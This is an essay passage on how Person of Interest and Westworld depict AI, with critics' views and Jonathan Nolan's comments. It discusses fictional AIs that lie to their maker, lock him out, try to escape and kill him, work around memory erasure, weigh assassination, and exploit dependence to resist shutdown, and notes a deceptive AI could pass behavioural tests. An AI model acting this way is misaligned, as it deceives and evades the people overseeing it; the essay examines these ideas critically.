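Finch's safeguard also has a flaw. If the Machine crashes, it restarts and calls a phone booth in the New York Public Library, and whoever answers gets complete access to it for 24 hours. Decima writes a virus to trigger this. Real hackers do much the same when they get around a strong password by attacking the password-reset procedure.

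The critics discussed the limited output as protection against the government, while AI-safety researchers have considered similar restrictions because a system confined to very short answers has little chance to manipulate the people who read them. The Machine sends only nine digits, but it chooses which ones, and its choice determines where Reese goes with his gun.

### The congressman

Watts admired the "inevitable trolley paradox" in which a machine built to protect human life decides that the best way to do so is to assassinate someone. The trolley problem is a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

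He was referring to "Death Benefit", the April 2014 episode in which Finch walks out over a congressman's number. The congressman, Roger McCourt, publicly opposes mass surveillance, so the team assumes that gunmen from Decima have come to kill him. They are actually protecting him, because he has secretly agreed to help Decima in return for stock-market tips. Since nobody else seems to want him dead, the team concludes that the Machine does.

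A simple calculation could lead the Machine to favour killing McCourt. Suppose its only goal is to minimise deaths. It expects Samaritan to kill *N* people if Samaritan gets the feeds, and it estimates that killing McCourt has a probability *p* of preventing this. The assassination would kill one person and save *pN* lives on average, so the Machine will favour it whenever *pN* is greater than 1. If Samaritan would kill a thousand people, a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand is enough.

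Finch wanted fewer deaths and assumed this ruled out murder, but a machine given only the stated goal doesn't have that assumption. The Machine can therefore target McCourt without malfunctioning or having a grudge against him.

The obvious fixes don't work very well. Finch could make the Machine count a death it causes as a hundred times worse than one it fails to prevent. It would then recommend murder only when *pN* was greater than 100, but a big enough threat would still meet that condition. If he forbade killing absolutely, the Machine would have to let Samaritan start, however many people died. He would also have to define killing, including whether the Machine kills someone if it knows he is about to be shot and withholds the number.

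The Machine could have stopped McCourt without killing him, since it presumably had proof of the stock tips and could have ruined him with it. Finch's team tries something similar six months later, when it threatens to reveal a newly elected governor's past unless she resigns. For a machine that counts only deaths, sparing McCourt's life would be a tiny advantage. If a thousand lives depend on the outcome, killing him is the better plan if it is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to succeed.

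"Death Benefit" is therefore a good example of how a reasonable goal can produce a plan that its author finds appalling. The example is unusual because the plan might have been right. In the season finale, once Samaritan is running, Root points out that killing McCourt would have prevented it. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest Deus Ex Machina* (2014) noted that dozens of innocent people had died and left viewers to decide whether the team had chosen well. Plenty of people would defend killing McCourt, but hardly anyone would defend an AI that killed humanity so that a machine could press its reward button, as in the *Elementary* episode.

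The human characters can't agree either. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*, Finch says in the episode that if the Machine is asking them to commit murder, "that's a place I can't go". Doux Reviews (2014) focused more on the two killers, Shaw and Reese. Shaw, who had spent the season complaining that she was only allowed to shoot people in the knees, decides that contract killing for an AI is too much. Reese has just lost Carter and isn't sure he can live with doing nothing. PopOptiq's *Person of Interest Season 3 Episode 20 Death Benefit* credited the episode with finally showing why Samaritan would be such a problem.

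The Machine is in constant contact with Root, who would probably shoot McCourt if it asked. A system that cared only about reducing deaths would send her, but the Machine doesn't. It reaches its conclusion the way the dangerous AI of the theory does, then asks people who might refuse and accepts their answer.

"If-Then-Else", a later episode from January 2015, makes the congressman's case stranger. In a flashback to 2003, Finch teaches the Machine to play chess. He then says he dislikes the game because it comes from an age that valued some lives above others, and tells the Machine that "real people aren't pieces". Nussbaum quotes this speech at length. The writers added it nine months after "Death Benefit", but in the story it happens eleven years before, so the Machine already knew Finch's objection when it sent him McCourt's number, but did not share it.

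### The versions that attacked Finch

Watts also praised the idea that Finch had to discard many earlier versions before he made one that wouldn't trick him or kill him. Those earlier versions appear in flashbacks in "Prophets", the episode one LessWrong commenter had recommended.

In October 2001, Finch finds a piece of code he didn't write. The Machine tells him he wrote it, and he shuts it down. The next version, in November, locks out his partner, Nathan Ingram, hacks Ingram's computer and ignores Finch's commands until he pulls the plug. On New Year's Eve, another version asks to be let out. When Finch refuses, it sets a server on fire and tries to suffocate him. Nussbaum enjoyed this as a joke about old horror films, in which the mad scientist has to smash his own creation.

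The small lie about the code is the most convincing of the three, because a designer might easily overlook it. In each case, Finch also stands between the AI and a goal, usually more access or freedom. The Person of Interest Wiki counts 43 versions. One learned to care about people, and the rest tried to escape, kill Finch or kill one another.

The wiki also dates the first test of the successful version to January 1, 2002, the day after the fire. The most important technical question in the series is how Finch went overnight from a machine that set a fire to one that was compassionate, and the flashbacks barely explain it. They show him teaching a machine that is already friendly. In 2003, for example, it helps him win at blackjack, and he deliberately loses the money and tells it that its purpose is to help people in general, not him.

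Finch's method has a more serious weakness, which neither Watts nor Nussbaum raised. He got rid of 42 versions of the Machine because he caught them misbehaving. Both a version that cared about people and one that was better at lying would have passed his tests. The Machine's conduct over the next decade is reassuring, but a deceptive version might also have behaved well for that long.

The fifth season shows how fragile the Machine's goodwill could be. When the team restores it from the briefcase, it has lost its sense of time, so everything in its memory seems to be happening today. It remembers Finch shutting down its 42 predecessors, Root's murders and Reese's work for the CIA. It decides that all three people are threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch wins it back by showing it photographs of the people they have saved together. Being wrong about when these events happened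 was enough to make the Machine dangerous, even though its values may not have changed.

### Erasing its memory

Watts called the Machine's nightly loss of memory a "surprisingly tragic revelation", since the whole program dies at midnight and is "endlessly born again". Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life*, io9's review of the 2013 episode that revealed the memory loss, went further, discussing the erasures under the heading "Crimes Against AI" and calling Finch's creation "basically his child".

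Newitz also valued the show's treatment of these safeguards, partly because it presented them as a wrong done to the Machine. Nussbaum agreed, and wrote of "terrible abuses" against a being that could suffer. In a flashback to 2006, Finch justifies the safeguards by telling Ingram that letting the Machine grow beyond its programming is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". Ingram thinks the erasure is cruel because "memories make us who we are".

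The safety complaint and the moral complaint are separate, and one can be right when the other is wrong. The erasure doesn't prevent the Machine from making long-term plans, because the Machine pays people to type its memories back in. Someone who thinks Finch has wronged the Machine would object even more if the erasure had worked. If the Machine feels nothing, the moral complaint disappears, but the danger is just as great. Critics who admired the series for its sympathy towards an imprisoned mind were therefore not necessarily saying that it had got AI risk right. Many of them wanted Finch to loosen the restraints that a cautious engineer would have tried to repair.

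io9 did notice that Finch's restrictions could also kill people. When he discovered that Ingram was secretly using the irrelevant numbers to save lives, he wrote a short program to stop the Machine from sending them. Ingram's own number came up soon afterwards, and nobody saw it.

The loophole's design is quite realistic. A system that loses all its memory can still follow a long-term plan if it can store notes somewhere else. Developers now extend chatbots' memory in roughly this way, by saving notes outside the model and feeding them back in later.

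### How plausible was the computing?

Watts's favorite details were easy to miss. The picture often switches to the Machine's point of view, where symbols around people's faces change as it overhears something new. Minor characters are named after computing pioneers such as Turing and von Neumann. While Control's people are torturing Root, the Machine sends her Morse code through a nearby mobile phone, in beeps too high for anyone over forty to hear. People lose the ability to hear the highest frequencies as they age, so this could work, although Root isn't much younger than her captors.

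The commenters on Watts's blog disagreed about the rest. One found the technical jargon in the early seasons "just painful" and preferred to think Finch was making it up to amuse himself. Another said their son, a computer engineer, thought it was the only show on television that portrayed computer security accurately. A third pointed out that Finch's use of Wi-Fi signals as a makeshift radar was a real technique that had been in the news only months before.

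The show's computers combine real and invented technology. In an episode from May 2012, the list of components shown when the Machine starts up includes neural networks alongside invented items such as "recursion processors". This gives some support to Nolan's later statement that he had been thinking about neural networks early on. In the fifth season, the team rebuilds the Machine on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles. The idea had some basis, since the US Air Force had built a supercomputer from about 1,700 of them in 2010, but 300 would be very few for a superintelligence.

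The typists are much harder to believe. A fast typist manages perhaps 400 characters a minute, or about 190,000 in an eight-hour day. A hundred of them would enter about 19 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a few photographs, which is too little for the memories of a machine that watches a whole country. The machine can also found companies and hire staff, so it could have rented storage instead. Nussbaum had a better reason to like the scene, which was the strangeness of Finch and Root standing inside an AI's brain made of printouts.

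She also praised "If-Then-Else" for showing how the Machine thinks. While the team is trapped in the stock exchange, the action freezes and the Machine imagines sending Finch and Root one way and Reese and Fusco another. Finch dies, so it goes back to the start and swaps the pairs' routes, and Reese and Root die. It runs out of time with a plan that gives the team a 2.07% chance of survival, which rises to 22.48% when Shaw arrives with explosives.

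Nussbaum, who has studied computer science, recognised this as a decision tree and called such trees a core component of all real AI. "All" is too strong, because a program that recognises faces doesn't need to plan anything. But chess programs do search this way, trying a move, working out the likely replies, scoring the result and going back to try another. The Machine's task is harder because it has to predict frightened people with guns, who don't follow fixed rules as chess pieces do. Small errors about each person would soon add up, so a figure as exact as 2.07% would mean very little.

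### Stephen Hawking and the open letter

The open letter that io9 connected with Samaritan's plan to take over the government was fairly mild. It predicted great benefits from AI and called for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risks, organised the letter, and thousands of people, including many AI researchers, began signing it in January 2015.

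The episode io9 reviewed contains a better example than the takeover plot. Control demands to see a hard drive her agents seized for Samaritan. Samaritan's representative refuses and switches the system off. Without it, Control and her superior have no intelligence, so they give in. Greer gloats that they can have the car but not the keys.

The officials in this scene have come to depend on an AI so completely that they can't bear to turn it off, so nobody needs to disable the switch. This undercuts the common assumption that people could turn off a dangerous AI. But Greer's company controls the AI, so the scene is mainly about a supplier's power over its customer, whereas the letter was mostly about whether AI would obey anyone. io9's review didn't discuss this difference, and it ended with the question of whether the plan to control the government was a red herring.

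### A machine that is never wrong

Some critics who admired the AI were uneasy about the politics. Nussbaum was frustrated that the series never questions why the Machine exists. It takes for granted that terrorists threaten Americans every day and that only mass surveillance stops them, which in her view "fatally undermines" its criticism of surveillance. io9 had made a similar point in April 2014, calling the show's effective spying a fantasy. That January, a federal oversight board had reported finding no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

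Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016), two scholars in Spain, found only "timid hints" of a critique of American democracy in the series. But in *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, a short piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, Soave found "countless examples" of the folly of letting governments trade liberty for security. Both readings have a basis in the episodes, since the officials are murderous but the surveillance works.

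The Machine's accuracy is probably the least realistic thing about it. Suppose 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning an attack, and a system judges 99% of people correctly. It will identify 2,970 of the plotters but also accuse about three million innocent people, so only about one accusation in a thousand will be right. The bare number is a tolerable safeguard only because the Machine doesn't make this kind of mistake. If it did, most of the people Shaw shot would have been innocent, and she would have had no explanation from the Machine that might have made her hesitate.

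### Formula, exposition and stock characters

Watts opened his essay with a list of clichés, including the honest policewoman, the haunted stranger and the villain with his "mandatory British accent". He thought the pilot had a wonderful premise but that the writers immediately wasted it on victims of the week, with the Machine as a "fortune-cookie dispenser". The exposition still annoyed him in 2015. Finch would phone his colleagues in the middle of a job to tell them the name and profession of someone they had been following for hours.

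He still liked parts of the first season, mainly the glimpses of the Machine's point of view, and the payphone scene hooked him a full season before his friends had promised the series would get good. Willison also thought the first season was weaker, and referred new viewers to io9's guide to its essential episodes. One of Watts's commenters, who watched while doing the dishes, thought a fan could cut each season to about four hours. Others told Watts they had loved the first two seasons.

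The acting is more a matter of taste. Watts called Jim Caviezel's delivery "one-note" and said he was much better as Jesus in *The Passion of the Christ*. *Person of Interest Death Benefit*, a 2014 A.V. Club review, described his restrained style as sly and funny.

*How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television*, published by Gizmodo's io9 after the finale, gave the best defence of the weekly-case formula. Two AIs that can both see everything are hard to tell apart on screen. After two seasons of rescues, viewers knew what the Machine did with its information, so Samaritan's behaviour was shocking by contrast. This is a good argument for weekly cases, but it doesn't excuse the dialogue, and the series could probably have established that the Machine saves people in fewer than 45 episodes.

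### A more lovable Machine

Watts mainly praised the series because it "doesn't pretend that smart equals human". He wrote this in April 2015, a year before the Machine took on Root's voice. The Machine also copies her manner and turns of phrase, and in the finale it appears to Finch as Root and talks with him about human life. Soave had already noticed its "increasingly human affection" for the heroes. io9 saw this affection as a strength of the show, since Samaritan has only pawns, but it makes the Machine much more like the friendly computers that Watts was tired of.

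An affectionate AI is possible, and Finch had spent years trying to make one. But viewers who love the Machine stop asking whether they should trust it. By the last season its side is simply the good side, and hardly anybody mentions the congressman.

Nussbaum thought the finale was sentimental and rather too neat, as if the writers wanted to undo what they had unleashed. She preferred an idea that Root raises shortly before her death. The Machine has to simulate people to predict them, and it has become so good at this that its dead friends are in some sense "still in there". Root finds this comforting, but in "If-Then-Else" the Machine watches its simulated friends die again and again while it looks for a better plan. If the copies are good enough to count as people, the Machine has repeatedly killed them to save the originals. The series never explores this possibility.

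## 2015 to 2022: from Person of Interest to Westworld

A week after CBS broadcast "If-Then-Else" in January 2015, Nolan joked to Gizmodo about a spin-off set inside the Machine's simulations, where the writers could bring Shaw back from the dead. He was already working on *Westworld*, a series about characters who die and come back, which ran on HBO for four seasons from October 2016 to August 2022. Lifelike robots called hosts fill a theme park that imitates the Old West, where rich visitors shoot and rape them. The staff then repair the hosts, erase their memories and send them back out for the next guests.

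*Westworld* overlapped with *Person of Interest*, although Semafor called it the "next logical step" after the earlier series. HBO ordered the *Westworld* pilot in August 2013, before Samaritan had appeared on CBS, and Nolan worked on both series for almost three years. Some of the ideas they share may therefore have started in *Westworld*.

### J.J. Abrams's suggestion

J.J. Abrams, a producer of both series, had wanted to remake Michael Crichton's 1973 film *Westworld* for more than twenty years, according to SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy*. The film follows two guests at a park whose robots start killing people. Nolan told Collider that Abrams called him and Lisa Joy and asked what would happen if they started with the robots instead of the guests.

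According to Semafor, Abrams suggested a show with more of "the point of view of the robots", and the couple then chose Crichton's film as its basis. But Abrams probably brought them the film too. Farmer's *Art of Darkness* quoted Nolan in 2017 as saying that Abrams "came to us with the series idea in the first place".

Joy, a former lawyer who had written for the spy drama *Burn Notice*, had never seen the film. Nolan had seen it as a child and said in NPR's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age* (2016) that its robot gunslinger still gave him "nightly panics". Joy seems to have taken the robots' side more readily than Nolan. The Mary Sue's *Lisa Joy Is the Heart and Soul of Westworld*, which discusses a New Yorker interview with the couple, suggested she had responded more strongly than Nolan to Abrams's idea. She said she had always over-identified with inanimate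 objects, even gummy bears.

Not everyone felt that way about the hosts. Joy told SlashFilm that people she liked had said scenes she considered tragic didn't matter, because the staff would wipe the host and put it back the next day. Players usually think of minor characters in a video game the same way. She and Nolan therefore tried to make the audience care about the hosts from the first episode. This also affected how they wrote the human characters. Nolan told Farmer that they had hoped to show some good experiences in the park, but everything "tilted a little darker" as they wrote from the hosts' perspective.

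### A mind with a body

In January 2015, Nolan told Gizmodo that the AI in *Person of Interest* was barely humanised, whereas the new series, *Westworld*, would have an embodied AI whose consciousness depended much more on its physical form.

While editing the pilot, he and Joy learned how much the body mattered. They used visual effects to slow the actors' blinks, eye movements and responses so that the hosts would seem less human, but past a certain point viewers lost sympathy for them. Nolan told NPR that if they took a little of the light out of Evan Rachel Wood's eyes, "you literally stop caring about the characters". Wood plays Dolores, a rancher's daughter and the oldest host in the park.

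This was only an informal test on whoever saw the early versions, but the result is awkward for a series about whether robots are conscious. A slower blink doesn't change what a host can feel, so viewers were reacting to a face rather than to evidence of a mind. *Person of Interest* had made viewers sympathize with a Machine that had no face, although this took years and the show eventually gave it Amy Acker's voice.

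In the later seasons of *Westworld*, a mind is less tied to one body. A host's mind is stored in a small sphere that fits into other bodies, and in the third season Dolores makes several copies of herself. She puts one into a replica of Charlotte Hale, an executive at Delos, the company that owns the park. This copy grows attached to Hale's young son and eventually turns against Dolores. Nolan said in TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* that the writers wanted to take the same person, "put them in different circumstances" and see what happened.

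So a host can survive a change of body, but living the life that comes with the new body changes the host. Dolores's copies come to have different goals, much like the departments of the CIA, which Nolan had earlier compared to the Machine because they worked against one another. The Machine's many versions never clearly had different goals.

### Memory and the duties of a maker

A *Person of Interest* fan reviewing *Westworld* for Film Daze called it "more of a remix" than a development of the earlier series. The most obvious element the two share is the erasure of memory. Finch deletes the Machine's memories because he is afraid of what it might become. In *Westworld*, Delos erases its hosts' memories for commercial reasons, since a host that remembered one guest would be no use to the next. The erasure fails in both series, and the AI starts to form a continuous idea of its own life.

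Nolan told GamesRadar in 2018 that the hosts' memory was extremely detailed "but also forbidden". Dolores can't tell her memories from the present because they are just as vivid, so she mixes up events decades apart. The restored Machine makes the same mistake in the fifth season of *Person of Interest*, which CBS broadcast months before *Westworld* began.

Film Daze also compared the inventors. Robert Ford (Anthony Hopkins) created the hosts with a partner, Arnold, who dies before the main story begins, as Ingram does in *Person of Interest*. Arnold had decided that the hosts were conscious and tried to stop the park from opening. Ingram quarrelled with Finch because he wanted to save the people behind the "irrelevant" numbers too. Finch and Ford each eventually come to share their dead partner's view, but Finch takes up Ingram's work of rescuing people, whereas Ford prepares the hosts for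 a violent confrontation and has Dolores kill him.

Joy described the makers' mistake in WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* in May 2018. She said people think that "if we created it, we'll always be able to control it", but like Finch, she doubted that they should rely on this. She also called people parents to the hosts, who had learned some bad lessons from them. Finch at least tried to teach the Machine that people matter, but the hosts learned mostly from guests who had come to the park to hurt them.

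### Victims instead of overseers

The first episode of *Westworld* opens with the park's staff asking Dolores "Can you hear me?", a question Film Daze recognised from *Person of Interest*, where the Machine asks it of the people who work for it. The first season also ends to the same Radiohead song as the third season of *Person of Interest*, "Exit Music (For a Film)", but in *Westworld* the AIs are rising against the people who abused them.

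In *Person of Interest*, Finch has to decide how much a powerful AI should be allowed to do. The hosts in *Westworld* have almost no power for most of the first season, so the main question is whether the guests are wronging anybody. The show approaches this question through a theory from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who proposed in 1976 that ancient people heard their own thoughts as the voices of gods and became conscious when they stopped doing so. Arnold used this theory to design the hosts. Dolores hears a voice in her head throughout the season and finally understands that it is her own. Root also follows a voice in *Person of Interest*, but hers comes from the Machine.

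Jaynes's theory is very controversial, and a machine that recognised its own inner voice might still feel nothing. Nolan seemed more interested in whether people would accept any proof of machine consciousness. He told SlashFilm in 2016 that people might not notice when machines become conscious, or might keep changing the criteria because they dislike the idea of machines as smart as they are.

His example was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. In the Turing test, judges talk to a program and a person and try to tell which is which, and the chatbot passed by the rules of a 2014 contest. Nolan complained that people had immediately started making excuses, but they had good reasons to discount the result. The program convinced only 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, and its pose as a foreign child excused its mistakes. Chatbots have since become far more convincing, and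 few people take this as proof that they are conscious. That fits Nolan's prediction, but it may also mean that conversation was never a good test of consciousness.

Nolan could settle such questions on screen, though nobody could do the same for a real machine. At the end of the first season, a host named Maeve gets off the train that would have taken her out of the park, and it is unclear whether she chose to or somebody programmed her to. Nolan told Farmer that he had saved hand-held camerawork for hosts who were coming alive, and that the first such shot shows Maeve deciding to leave the train.

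### "A flight of fancy"

In January 2015, Nolan told Gizmodo that viewers thought *Person of Interest* was fanciful until they realised it was real and "just hasn't been reported in the paper yet". When WBUR asked in 2018 whether AI would develop as it does in *Westworld*, he replied, "No, not at all," and called the series "a flight of fancy, and a parable, more than anything else".

He said real AI was taking the form of voice assistants, programs that sift data, and the algorithms that decide what people see on social media. He described social media as a "dress rehearsal" for AI, meaning a test of whether people would build it responsibly, and thought they had failed badly. No government agency was responsible for monitoring or regulating AI.

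Joy argued in the same interview that an intelligence without a body could do more damage than robots that look like people, because people would trust it with their data and assume that this had no consequences. By that reasoning, Person of Interest had shown the more realistic danger. Its AI Samaritan has no body and depends on data that frightened officials agree to give it.

On June 12, 2018, Nolan and Joy spoke at E3, a video-game trade fair in Los Angeles. Their moderator, the game writer Tom Bissell, was sceptical about the singularity. According to The Verge's *Westworld creator on the future of AI*, Nolan agreed that real AI was "a long way out from what the show portrays", but said people would be lucky if the future looked like *Westworld*. He said that algorithms were running more and more of people's lives, and that the data behind those algorithms had no conscience. He thought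 people should fear "artificial stupidity" rather than artificial intelligence.

He seems to have meant software that is good at one narrow task, such as keeping people on a website, but doesn't understand what else it does to them. This describes a recommendation algorithm fairly well. But making the software more intelligent wouldn't necessarily help. If an AI fully understood the harm but its only goal was still to keep people watching, it would just get better at that. This is close to the danger Omohundro described. Nolan made a stronger point when he said that people should talk more about "artificial morality", since both clever and stupid systems can lack it.

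His E3 remark is consistent with his 2014 forecast of AGI within ten years, because a convincing host would need a body as well as a mind. But he was now talking much more about software that people already used.

### Rehoboam and Samaritan

*Westworld* moved in the same direction. In the second season, Delos turns out to have been secretly recording its guests to copy their minds, and the copies prove surprisingly simple. Mellor (2018) reported from a London screening that the finale started from the idea that humans have no free will, an idea that at first felt to Nolan like "a bit of a science-fiction conceit". In the third season, which began in March 2020, a company uses predictions of human behaviour to run the world outside the park.

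The company is called Incite, and its supercomputer is Rehoboam. It mines data, manages finances and ranks workers to determine which jobs they can get, according to *What You Need To Know About 'Westworld' Season 3* (Preston, 2020). Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* reported that Incite promises it can solve problems "as big as climate change" or as personal as a choice of career. Serac, the man behind it, imprisons or otherwise removes people who don't fit Rehoboam's plans. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review* noted that he did this even to his own brother.

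Rehoboam, *Westworld*'s predictive computer, reminded several critics of the Machine. Preston saw a strong resemblance, and The A.V. Club's *A new mind behind a familiar face as Westworld hits its stride* called Rehoboam "more or less a direct lift". Marrone wrote in *Parallel AIs* that both machines eliminate uncertainty to save humanity from destruction, but only the Machine seems to have any empathy. He had started watching *Person of Interest* because Reddit users pointed out the similarity, and he liked it much better than *Westworld*'s third season.

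Rehoboam resembles Samaritan more closely than it does the Machine. The Machine gives Finch only a number, and he has to work out the rest, so it hardly eliminates uncertainty. Rehoboam and Samaritan both arrange people's lives according to their predictions. They also sort everyone into categories, and people in the wrong category tend to disappear in both series. Soave described Samaritan's two categories as assets and threats to its existence. Preston was writing after one episode of the *Westworld* season and The A.V. Club after three, when Rehoboam's predictions were clearer than what it did with them. Marrone had only reached the third season of *Person of Interest*, in which Samaritan first appears.

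Samaritan hides its existence from the public, while Incite advertises Rehoboam but conceals how much it decides. In Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner*, an interview from before the third season, Nolan said the season's world "does not look like a dystopia -- at least at first". He had said much the same about Samaritan's invisible dystopia in 2015. In the interview, he also said the season's future was basically a straight line from the present, with capital and power concentrated in a technological elite. Gizmodo reported that he and Joy had planned some version of the season from very early on.

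Rehoboam's more original feature is that it can make its own predictions come true. Caleb, a former soldier who becomes Dolores's ally, can't find a decent job. She shows him that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself and therefore treats giving him a better life as pointless, which makes his suicide more likely.

Suppose that one in ten men like Caleb would end up badly with a good job and five in ten without one. If the system denies good jobs to all of them, half will end up badly, and its pessimistic predictions will look reasonable. It will never collect evidence that nine in ten would have been fine with good jobs. The Machine's predictions don't have this fault, because Finch and Reese use them to prevent the predicted events.

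Nolan agreed with Entertainment Weekly that the season was about technology that predicts and shapes behaviour, and called this "a feedback loop". His example was Netflix. When he was growing up, television had only a few channels, so he came across programmes he would never have chosen. Someone who sees only what an algorithm expects them to like may never discover that they like anything else. But he admitted that people weren't terrified of these systems because "they really don't work". Nobody watches only what Netflix recommends. Rehoboam is his idea of what would happen if recommendations became much better and people couldn't ignore them.

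Both stories also end with an AI accepting its own destruction. Like the Machine, Dolores sacrifices herself, in her case so that Caleb and Maeve can shut down Rehoboam. Nolan wrote that finale with Denise Thé, who had helped lead the writing of *Person of Interest*'s last season, and he joked to TheWrap that she was now responsible for killing off characters played by Taraji P. Henson, Amy Acker, Jim Caviezel and Evan Rachel Wood.

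Thé compared Dolores to a child who grows up and takes care of her parent. She said Dolores had wanted the human world for herself, but decided to help humans after discovering that they weren't free either. Nolan spoke of her "forgiving humanity". The Machine, which had far less to forgive, had made a similar choice four years earlier.

In the fourth season, released in 2022, Hale's hosts conquer humanity and make people live in loops, as the hosts once did. Joy and several actors told De Souza that working on the show had made them more worried about AI. HBO cancelled *Westworld* that November, before Nolan and Joy could make the final season they had planned. Nolan had told Farmer in 2017 that they already knew the ending.

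### Sam Altman, DeepMind and the "reveries"

*Westworld* had more prestige in Silicon Valley than a CBS crime show, and HBO encouraged the connection. Nolan recalled in early 2026 that the network had been presenting itself as a technology company to attract a buyer and compete with Netflix. Drummond, in *Fallout Producer Jonathan Nolan on AI*, quoted Nolan's account of the pilot's first large screening. HBO's chief executive, Richard Plepler, arranged with the investor Yuri Milner to hold it at Milner's "enormous house in Mountain View". Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was master of ceremonies and brought his colleagues.

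Semafor describes a premiere in San Francisco, more than thirty miles away, with Altman in the audience. The two accounts probably refer to the same evening, since people often call the whole region "San Francisco". Milner's best-known house is in Los Altos Hills, a few miles from Mountain View, so Nolan's version may not be exact either.

Nolan told Drummond that the success of *Westworld* had brought him and Joy into this group of people "from the beginning", and that they became close to some of them while making the series. He also said he had been hearing stories "15 years ago" about DeepMind before Google bought it. One story, about the criteria for ending an experiment, "went straight into *Westworld*".

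Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so if Nolan heard these stories before the sale, he heard them at least two years before the 2016 screening. Fifteen years before the interview would be 2011, when *Person of Interest* began. He may have met more people in AI through the screening, but his contacts in the field must go back further, probably to the people he consulted for *Person of Interest*.

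Nolan didn't say what DeepMind's criteria were or where they appear in *Westworld*. They may have inspired the staff's arguments over when to withdraw a host that behaves oddly. That decision is difficult because a strange result might be a fault, a danger or the discovery the researchers were hoping for. Finch faces the same decision in "Prophets", which CBS broadcast nine months after Google bought DeepMind, but Nolan connected the DeepMind story only with *Westworld*.

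Researchers were also becoming more careful about what they told Nolan. In 2016 he told SlashFilm that people didn't want to discuss AI on the record because of the "arms race" in Silicon Valley. He thought Google and Facebook wanted AGI partly because it would let them show people exactly the right advertisements. He also praised OpenAI for trying to keep AI from becoming "a proprietary, closed system", though OpenAI has since kept its strongest models closed. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) reports that Elon Musk joined Nolan at a *Westworld* session at South by Southwest in 2018.

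The boldest claim about *Westworld*'s influence concerns the "reveries", which Ford adds to the hosts in a software update. They are small gestures and habits, such as a tic or a favourite song, that make a host seem more human. Each one draws on an old memory that the staff believe they have erased. The memory is still there, but the host normally can't reach it, much as a deleted file often stays on a computer for a while after its index entry is removed. Repeating the gesture gives the host a way back to the memory. As Dolores recovers more of her past, she starts to understand what people have done to her.

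In 2025, Nolan told Semafor that he had spoken directly with people in AI who were "basing some of their ideas on the reveries". He wasn't sure whether to be alarmed or flattered. Semafor reported as fact that some AI labs had based new techniques on them, and said in its headline that *Westworld* was helping to build AI. The only evidence for the claim is Nolan's word, and he named no person, company or technique. No developer is known to have confirmed it.

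It isn't far-fetched, because memory is a serious problem for AI developers. The roboticist Robin Murphy told Science Friday in 2018 that nobody could build realistic AI without something like memory, since people need common ground to talk. In a reverie, something in the present leads the host to an old experience, much as a chatbot retrieves notes stored outside the model. But researchers at Facebook and DeepMind had already published neural networks with a separate memory in 2014, two years before *Westworld* reached television. A developer might have found the reveries helpful for thinking about the problem without getting the basic method from them.

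## 2023 to 2026: the series rediscovered and Nolan's later views

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month HBO cancelled *Westworld*. Millions of people were soon talking to an AI every day, and journalists looked for older stories that had imagined one. By then *Person of Interest* had been off the air for more than six years.

### New viewers

In October 2024, the Spanish newspaper El Español published *Ni 'Westworld' ni 'Black Mirror'* (Morillo, 2024), which recommended the series as the best one about artificial intelligence, ahead of both shows in the title. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the AI boom had given the series "a moment". Its main evidence was Nolan's remark that people now bring up the show with him more than almost anything else he has made. But Nolan was describing the people he meets, and he knows a lot of people in the AI industry.

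Semafor also wrote that the series got little critical recognition when it aired, apart from Kate Aurthur of BuzzFeed, who called it "the most subversive show on television". That overlooks io9, Watts and Nussbaum. But Semafor was probably right that few technologists were watching CBS in 2012, so many may only now be discovering the series.

Motamayor (2026) praised the show's "prescient thoughts on AI" in *15 Years Ago Today*, which SlashFilm published on September 22, 2026, the fifteenth anniversary of the premiere. According to the headline, CBS launched the series "quietly", although 13.3 million people watched the first episode. SlashFilm's tags list the source of the article idea as "Aud Dev Competitor Analysis". This probably means the site's audience-development staff had noticed rival sites covering the series, so the article is better evidence of public interest than of a critic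 changing their mind.

Some new viewers did connect the show with current events. In *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, a post on the technology blog Microsiervos, Wicho (2026) wrote that he had lost track of the series years earlier because its Spanish broadcaster kept changing the day and time. He found it on Netflix in the summer of 2026, watched all of it, and thought its moral questions had become more relevant. In the Straight Dope message board thread *"Person of Interest," a ~10-year old series whose time has come*, a new viewer was "hooked immediately" and remarked that AI hadn't been on everyone's mind during the original run.

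Netflix may have contributed as much to the revival of *Person of Interest* as ChatGPT. *Netflix Viewers Have Just Discovered This Batman-Inspired Series* (Pernalete, April 2026) introduced it as a gripping crime series from the writer of *The Dark Knight*. Nolan also had a hit in 2024 with *Fallout*, Amazon's series about the survivors of a nuclear war, and people who enjoy one series often look for the same person's earlier work. AI gives these viewers a reason to talk about *Person of Interest*, but it isn't necessarily why they started watching.

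### What the series predicted

Morillo credited the series with a fairly precise vision of the present, citing mass surveillance, the use of AI to analyse large amounts of data, and dependence on algorithms for decisions. All of these existed in some form when the series began. The NSA was already collecting data on a huge scale, and for decades banks had used credit scores to decide on loans. Nolan called the show "science fact" in 2011. He wasn't predicting these things, though he deserves credit for noticing them before most of his audience did.

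Semafor's examples are more specific. The first is that the Machine understands written and spoken language and predicts what people will do. Apple introduced its voice assistant, Siri, less than two weeks after the premiere, so speech recognition was hardly a forecast. Language models can now follow almost any conversation, which was still science fiction at the time, but nobody has built a machine that reliably predicts murders.

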